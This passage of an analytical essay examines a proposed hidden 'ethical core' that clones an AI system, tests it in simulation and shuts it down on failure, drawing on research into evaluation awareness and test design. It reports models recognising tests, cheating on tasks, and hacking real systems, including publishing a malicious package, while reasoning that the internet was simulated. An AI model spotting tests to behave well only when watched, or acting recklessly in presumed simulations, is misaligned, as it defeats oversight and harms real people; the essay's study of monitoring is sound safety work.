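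The patent extends the test to people. A security guard at a football match might watch crowd videos without knowing they are simulated, while the core checks whether the guard still calls for help when the crowd becomes unruly.

The patent allows the developers of an AI system to write both its ethical tests and its shutdown script. The developers know the system best but, like Volkswagen's engineers, they may have reasons to want tests that are easy to pass.

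A patent doesn't require a working prototype. In 2024, Tufts Now described what using the system "would involve" but didn't mention a robot that had it.

### The ethical digital twin

A similar idea has appeared in software engineering. *Responsible-AI-by-Design* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), a paper from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, collects patterns, or reusable solutions to common problems. One pattern, the "ethical digital twin", is a simulation of an AI system that developers use to look for ethical risks before the system goes into service. It can also check the system's decisions during operation, using real-world data. The paper lists its cost and its dependence on the quality of the simulation model as drawbacks.

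In *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2023), Lu, Zhu and colleagues add that the digital twin can alert the system or its user before an unethical decision takes effect. Alerting the system would defeat the purpose of the ethical core, which works only if the system never learns about the test. The twin also has no shutdown mechanism of its own. Lu and colleagues trace digital twins to NASA and cite other work by Arnold and Scheutz, but not the 2018 paper, so the two designs probably developed separately.

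As examples, they name NVIDIA DRIVE Sim and rfPro, two driving simulators that manufacturers can use to explore the limits of autonomous vehicles. These show that part of the idea is practical, but neither is a hidden layer that clones and tests the software of a car on the road. Nobody appears to have published a working version of the ethical core.

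## Whether a hidden, continual test can be relied on

No working ethical core exists to study, so the evidence on whether one could be relied on has to come from related tests, mostly of language models. The comparison is imperfect because most of these tests start the model in a situation an evaluator invented, whereas the core would copy a system in the middle of its work, with its memories intact.

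### Telling a test from reality

The test works only if the clone takes the simulation for the real world. Arnold and Scheutz say that a clone that notices the test can behave well until it is over. The original is then allowed to carry on, probably with the same ability to spot the next test.

Language models often recognise tests. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) summarises research in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 identified tests of its alignment and often identified their exact purpose. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six models. It distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones in all six, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

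A model may notice that it is being tested without acting on that awareness. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's estimates that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts from automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made the behaviour better or worse.

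Other experiments have had mixed results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a small and tentative study, peralice (2026) told models that their task was part of a test of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while its predecessor's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions. An ethical core could therefore fail a sound system that misunderstood the test, as well as pass a bad one that recognised it.

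The best evidence for Arnold and Scheutz comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used records of the institute's real coding sessions with an AI assistant to recreate the tasks in a simulation. They then showed models a real session and a simulated one and asked which was the test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62 per cent of the time. But when the simulation gave the assistant an opportunity to sabotage safety research, the models could tell the simulation from ordinary work. In these scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test in 26.5 per cent of cases, or 36.3 per cent when it reasoned first. For an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7 and 17.1 per cent.

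A simulation can imitate a system's everyday surroundings well, but a morally charged event is harder to disguise. How much this matters depends on the system's job. A rescue robot meets healthy people all the time, so a simulated one wouldn't seem odd, but an office assistant that suddenly gets the chance to ruin a safety project has more reason to suspect a test.

### Mistaking reality for a test

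The opposite mistake, taking the real world for a simulation, can do more damage. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real.

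Anthropic at first accepted that reasoning but later changed its mind. When its researchers replayed the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue the task. Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

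Anthropic then rebuilt the exercise as a true simulation. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31 per cent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. In every harmful run, the model had treated some part of the situation as fake. An ethical core would shut such a system down even if it behaved well whenever it believed its surroundings were real. That may be the right decision, because a system that is reckless when it thinks nothing is real will do harm as soon as it mistakes a real situation for a fake one.

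The ethical core tests only the clone, so the original gains no experience of simulated worlds from the tests. This is an advantage if, as Anthropic suspects, models lean towards believing they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one.

In a separate AISI test, the testers had deliberately switched on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the testers weren't sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree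 about whether this was because of better training or because the models knew they were being tested. The same dispute could arise whenever a system passed a test in an ethical core.

### The computational asymmetry

Arnold and Scheutz argue that even if the system finds out how the scenario generator works, it is very unlikely to be able to fake the right answer. They base this on a computational asymmetry, their claim that moral test cases are easy to make and check but hard to solve. They say the asymmetry remains however intelligent the system is and however much computing power it has.

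An honest clone has to find the same answer from the same perceptions. If the answer is too hard to find, a well-behaved system fails the test and the core shuts it down. But if a well-behaved system can find the answer, an equally capable deceptive one can too. In the rescue robot's test, the right response is to leave a healthy woman alone, and a robot that wanted to hide its habit of injuring people could do that as easily as a robot without the habit.

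A deceptive system might have trouble detecting when to pretend. If tests and reality look the same, it can guarantee that it passes only by behaving well all the time, in which case it does no harm. This is a good argument for the ethical core, but it relies on keeping the test hidden. It doesn't depend on the moral problems being hard.

The mathematical support for the asymmetry is also weak. Arnold and Scheutz compare it to cellular automata, grids of cells whose simple rules can generate patterns that are "recursively enumerable and thus not decidable". A set is recursively enumerable if a program can list its members, and decidable if a program can always tell whether something belongs to it. The "thus" is a mistake, because a program can list the even numbers and can also tell whether any given number is even. Some sets that a program can list are undecidable, but a robot choosing among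 a few possible actions is not an obvious case.

A problem that is hard in the worst case may still usually be easy. For example, nobody knows an efficient method that can tell, for every network, whether its points can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match. But if a coin toss decides whether each pair of points is linked, a large network will almost certainly contain four points that are all linked to one another, so three colours won't be enough. Arnold and Scheutz would have to show that the generator's typical stories are hard, and honest systems would then struggle with them too.

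### Whether the scenarios cover what matters

Arnold and Scheutz consider it much harder to create suitable scenarios than to hide the test. A scenario has to resemble the situations the system will really face and pose a moral problem as difficult as the ones in them. Otherwise, a pass gives little reason to trust the system outside the simulation. They call this challenge a variant of the frame problem, the old difficulty of getting a program to work out which facts matter to a decision.

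They also admit that their design does not yet distinguish between a system that commits a violation, one that helps another system commit it, and one that lets it happen nearby. A short test would miss harm that builds slowly. For example, a clone might share out resources in a way that looks fair on a small scale but leads to dire shortages over many years.

Generating scenarios has become more practical since 2018. *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches for revealing ethical tests when each simulation takes a lot of resources to run. In one example, a drone looks for fires in a semi-urban area and decides whether to spray retardant or keep searching. Thirty numbers define each scenario, but only nine matter, and they control things like the positions of a museum, a petrol station and homes. The simulation measures outcomes such as chemical damage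 and the risk of the fire spreading. A language model, standing in for the people affected, then compares pairs of outcomes according to a stated preference.

One statistical model learns from these results to predict what will happen in a scenario, and another learns to predict how people would judge it. The method uses both to choose the next scenarios, weighing how informative each would be against how well it fits the preference. It found up to twice as many of the best test cases as rival methods and improved coverage of the possible scenarios by a factor of 1.25. But it assumes that the system stays the same during testing and that the testers already know every outcome worth measuring. An ethical core is meant for systems that keep learning, and it would need to catch harms that nobody had listed.

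In Anthropic's open-source tool Petri, one language model follows a written scenario and plays the users and software around the model under test. If the tested model refuses or suspects a test, the first model can rewind the conversation and try something else. Anthropic's later tool Bloom starts from a description of a behaviour and writes the scenarios itself. AISI built its simulated coding assistant on Petri and added more realistic tools and instructions. Sonnet 4.5 judged this version less test-like than the original Petri 74 per cent of the time.

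Better tools haven't solved the problem of coverage. Anthropic audits its models before release with a more elaborate version of Petri, and these audits gave no warning of the 2026 incidents. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has now added one but expects other gaps remain.

Someone also has to decide which answers are correct. Parashar and colleagues tried their method on a power grid with two imaginary stakeholders. One cared most about serving neglected areas and the other wanted low costs, and the method produced different test cases for each. The researchers take no position on whether any ethical criterion is right. Arnold and Scheutz leave the choice of ethical perspective to the many stakeholders they expect to be involved.

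Schicktanz, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI-Assisted Ethics*, handle such disagreement by keeping people in the discussion. They propose simulating dementia-care technology with values taken from interviews, since some of those involved may put privacy above safety and others safety above privacy. People can use the results to compare designs, but "simulation does not replace ethical reflection". An ethical core has to turn the same disagreement into a pass or a fail. If it tested only norms that hardly anyone disputes, such as not injuring bystanders, its verdicts would be easier to defend, but it would leave out much of what Arnold and Scheutz want to test.

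### How many tests it takes

Suppose a system fails each test with probability *p*, and the tests are independent. The chance that it fails at least one of *n* tests is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For illustration, *p* can be the rate at which an AI agent cheats on tasks. On a benchmark that tempts agents to cheat, peralice found that Claude Fable 5.2 did so in about 10 per cent of runs on average. At that rate, an ethical core would need 29 tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure. If a system failed only one test in 125, the core would need 373 tests. That would take about 16 days at one test an hour and more than a year at one a day. Designers also can't count on more capable systems cheating less. UK AISI found that every model in its analysis of hacking tests tried to cheat some of the time, with no clear trend as capability increased.

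While the core runs its tests, the original system faces real moral choices. If these come up as often as the tests and the system fails both at the same rate, its first failure is as likely to happen in reality as in the simulation. With ten tests for every real choice, about ten out of eleven first failures would happen in the simulation. Frequent testing could therefore prevent a lot of harm, provided the core can match its simulation to the real surroundings often enough.

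The calculation is optimistic because tests from the same generator all miss the same situations. If a system misbehaves only in those situations, *p* is zero and no number of tests will reveal the misbehavior.

A pass also applies only to the system as it was when the core copied it. The original keeps learning, so tests spread over a year are tests of different versions of it. The core could get around this by starting hundreds of clones from one saved image and giving each a different story. Arnold and Scheutz describe only one clone per test, but their design would allow more, given enough computing power. Something would still have to watch the original between tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists simulated deployment alongside fixed tests, adversarial audits and monitoring during training and use.

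### Acting on a failed test

The more often the core tests a system, the more chances it has to fail a good one by mistake. If it wrongly fails a good system in one test out of 100, the chance of at least one false alarm in 373 tests is about 98 per cent. To keep that chance below 5 per cent, the core could make this mistake in no more than about one test in 7,300.

Automatic graders do make these mistakes. In the AISI study, a language model flagged a small share of the coding assistants' work as sabotage. People reviewed a sample of the flagged cases and found that every one was a false alarm, usually because the assistant had a reasonable justification for what it did. Developers sometimes accept false alarms for the sake of safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says the company chose a wider safety margin for its hacking safeguards, which therefore block some harmless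 requests. But blocking a request does far less harm than switching off a rescue robot mid-search.

The core could repeat a failed test from the saved image before stopping the original. If false alarms were purely random and occurred in one test out of 100, requiring two failures would cut the chance of a wrongful shutdown over 373 tests to about 4 per cent. Repeating the test wouldn't help if the answer it treats as correct was wrong, and a system that misbehaves only occasionally might pass the second time. Arnold and Scheutz mention a milder response, leaving a failed system in simulation, but in their detailed procedure the core shuts down the original after one failure.

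Whatever the threshold, the core still depends on its own off-switch. If that fails, even a correct verdict won't protect anyone.

Arnold and Scheutz reply to such difficulties that they never claimed passing the test was a guarantee, and that a big red button faces the same problems. They are right about slow harm, shared responsibility and disputed norms, which a person at a button would also have to judge. They also ask how someone who has stopped a system would judge the risk of restarting it. A button doesn't help with that, but running a copy in simulation would provide at least some evidence.

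The reply doesn't address the problems that simulation itself creates. A person can press a button because of what a system is actually doing, without deceiving it first, whereas the ethical core may shut down a system for something its clone did only in a simulation.
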